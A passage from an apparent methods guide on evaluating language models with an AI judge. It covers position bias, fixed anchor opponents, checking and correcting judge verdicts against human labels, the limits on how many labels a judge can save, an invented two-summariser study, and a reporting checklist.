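The gain from judging each article in both orders depends on r, the correlation between its two verdicts. Averaging them multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/2. If r is 0.6, 500 articles judged in both orders are as informative as 625 judged once. That takes 1,000 judgments, so if the newspaper has plenty of articles, it would estimate the win rate more precisely by judging 1,000 of them once each, in random order. If the judge's position bias is strong enough to make r negative, judging 500 articles in both orders is more precise.

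The simplest safeguard is to combine the two verdicts into one result per article and calculate the margin of error from those results. A similar problem arises when several comparisons share a prompt. Lit2Test compares six pairs of proposals for each set of papers. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole sets of papers instead of single pairs, the confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same.

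### Use fixed opponents for later versions

A developer who regularly tests new versions needs scores that remain comparable. *JP-TL-Bench* stores translations by 20 opponents, called anchors, and the verdicts from comparing them with each other. A new system translates the same 70 texts, and each translation is compared with those of all 20 anchors. The program then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the stored verdicts and the new system's verdicts, leaving out all other candidates, so testing another system later can't change the score.

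The benchmark's version number shows which scores are comparable. Fixing a data error changes only the last part of the number and keeps scores comparable, while replacing the set of anchors changes the first part and makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Lit2Test similarly requires rerunning every comparison if the judge changes.

Fixed anchors eventually become too weak to separate strong models. For English-to-Japanese translation, Gemini 3 Flash won 97.3% of its comparisons and Gemini 3 Pro won 97.5%, a difference of one or two verdicts out of about 680. Comparing the two models directly would reveal more. The 20 verdicts on each text share one candidate translation, so the margin of error should come from resampling the 70 texts rather than the 1,400 verdicts.

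### Check the judge against people

None of these steps shows whether people would agree with the judge. The newspaper should draw a random sample of articles and ask editors to choose between the two summaries of each, without telling them which program wrote which or what the judge decided.

Lit2Test checked its judge against three annotators, who compared 90 pairs of proposals. The judge had given a stable verdict on 60 of these pairs, and the annotators had a majority preference on 39 of those 60. The majority agreed with the judge on 34 of the 39, or 87%. That is a good result for clear cases, but those cases make up less than half of the 90 pairs. The annotators also agreed only modestly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24.

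The labels can also correct the judge's win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing. Let θ be the share of pairs on which editors prefer B, and w the share on which the judge does. When editors prefer B, the judge agrees with probability q_B, and when they prefer A, it agrees with probability q_A. Leaving out ties:

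w = q_B × θ + (1 − q_A) × (1 − θ)

θ = (w + q_A − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Suppose the judge picks B in 60% of pairs, q_B is 0.9 and q_A is 0.7. Then θ is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. Editors prefer each program equally often, and B's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

The correction is itself uncertain because q_A and q_B are estimates. If editors preferred A in 100 of the labelled pairs and B in another 100, the margin of error would be about 9 points even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also shows that more automated verdicts can't remove the uncertainty left by a small human sample. If the newspaper ignored the judge and counted only the 200 human choices, the margin would be about 7 points.

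Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real votes from Chatbot Arena. Their correction greatly reduced the bias in six models' win rates, but none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected win rates more precise than estimates from the human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do this.

A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs and adds the human win rate minus the judge's win rate on the labelled pairs. If the judge gives B 60% on the unlabelled pairs, and on the labelled pairs the judge gives B 61% and editors give it 52%, the corrected figure is 60 − 9, or 51%. In tests on real win rates, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method's confidence intervals were 35 to 44 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96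 points for the first formula.

Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice if the labelled articles are a random sample of the test set. The first formula also works when B wins more or less often in the labelled set than in the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. With either method, the newspaper can't safely reuse a correction from another pair of programs, because the judge may make different errors there.

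### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that n human labels combined with any number of judge verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This limit holds for any unbiased method of correcting the judge's verdicts with human labels, provided that it samples items at random and uses only right-or-wrong (or win-or-lose) verdicts.

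The paper's main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system succeeds. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, so 200 labels with the judge are equivalent to at most 400 without it.

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are right. A better judge with the same 90% agreement might reject all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' (ρ²) is 0.44. Combining its verdicts with 200 human labels therefore gives at most the precision of 360 human labels alone.

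In a pairwise test, "how often the system succeeds" means its win rate. If B wins 55% of the time and the judge agrees with editors 80% of the time, the theorem's condition doesn't hold, but the general limit still applies. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 80% agreement, 200 editor labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of about 310 editor labels alone. The judge would have to agree with editors more than about 85% of the time to save more than half of the labels.

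Experiments gave similar results. With GPT-4 judging the six models in MT-Bench, the greatest possible saving was always less than half. On exam questions, it exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one or, by a small margin, when a judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. A judge could also save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The same approach works for overlap scores, but Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which automatic metrics improved efficiency by only about 10%.

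### An invented study of two summarisers

Suppose the newspaper follows this procedure. A fact-checker checks both programs' summaries of 200 random articles against the articles, without knowing which program wrote each summary. Editors choose between the same summaries.

| Measure | A | B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 against the editor's summary, 600 articles | 31.0 | 26.5 | B lower by 3.7 to 5.3 |
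| Summaries with an unsupported claim, 200 articles | 6% | 13% | B higher by 2 to 12 points |
| Judge's win rate, 600 articles | 37% | 63% | B's win rate 60% to 66% |
| Editors' choices, 200 articles | 43% | 57% | B's share 50% to 64% |

B's lower ROUGE score could come from omissions or only from paraphrase. The judge clearly prefers B, and the editors seem to prefer B too, but by a smaller margin. B also makes unsupported claims about twice as often as A.

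Averaging these figures would hide the conflict. If the plan allowed B at most two more summaries per hundred with unsupported claims than A, B has not met that standard, and the newspaper should keep A for now, whatever B's win rate.

The next step is to find out why the judge preferred the less accurate program. Suppose only B's summary had an unsupported claim on 22 of the 200 articles. If the judge still chose B on 14 of them, it probably missed the errors or gave them little weight, and the newspaper should not rely on it to check accuracy. If it chose A on most of the 22, B's lead came from other articles, where B's summaries may be better. It would then be worth fixing B's errors and testing B on new articles.

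The decision would be different if both programs had an error rate of 6%. B's lower ROUGE score would then be a weak reason to reject it, since the judge and the editors both tended to prefer its summaries. An editor should still read some of B's lowest-scoring summaries to check whether they leave out important facts.

### What to report

- The hypothesis, sample and analysis plan, with the date of the plan and any later changes.
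- The exact version and settings of each tested system, and the stored outputs of any fixed opponents.
- The judge's model version, provider, full prompt, decoding settings, verdict parser and serving software, with the dates of the run.
- What the judge could see, including any reference, and whether it shares a developer with a tested system.
- How the study handled order, the win rate in each position, and how many verdicts changed when the order did.
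- The number of wins, losses, ties, conflicts, refusals and unreadable verdicts, and the rule for each.
- The number of different prompts, the confidence interval, and whether it came from resampling prompts or single verdicts.
- The flip rate on a repeated sample, with its definition.
- Who made the human judgements, how many they made, how the researchers chose the items, and how often the raters agreed with each other and with the judge.
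- The win rate before and after any correction, with the method and both intervals.
- Overlap scores with the source of the references, the software and its settings, and factual error rates separate from preferences.
- The raw outputs and verdicts, or the reason for withholding them.
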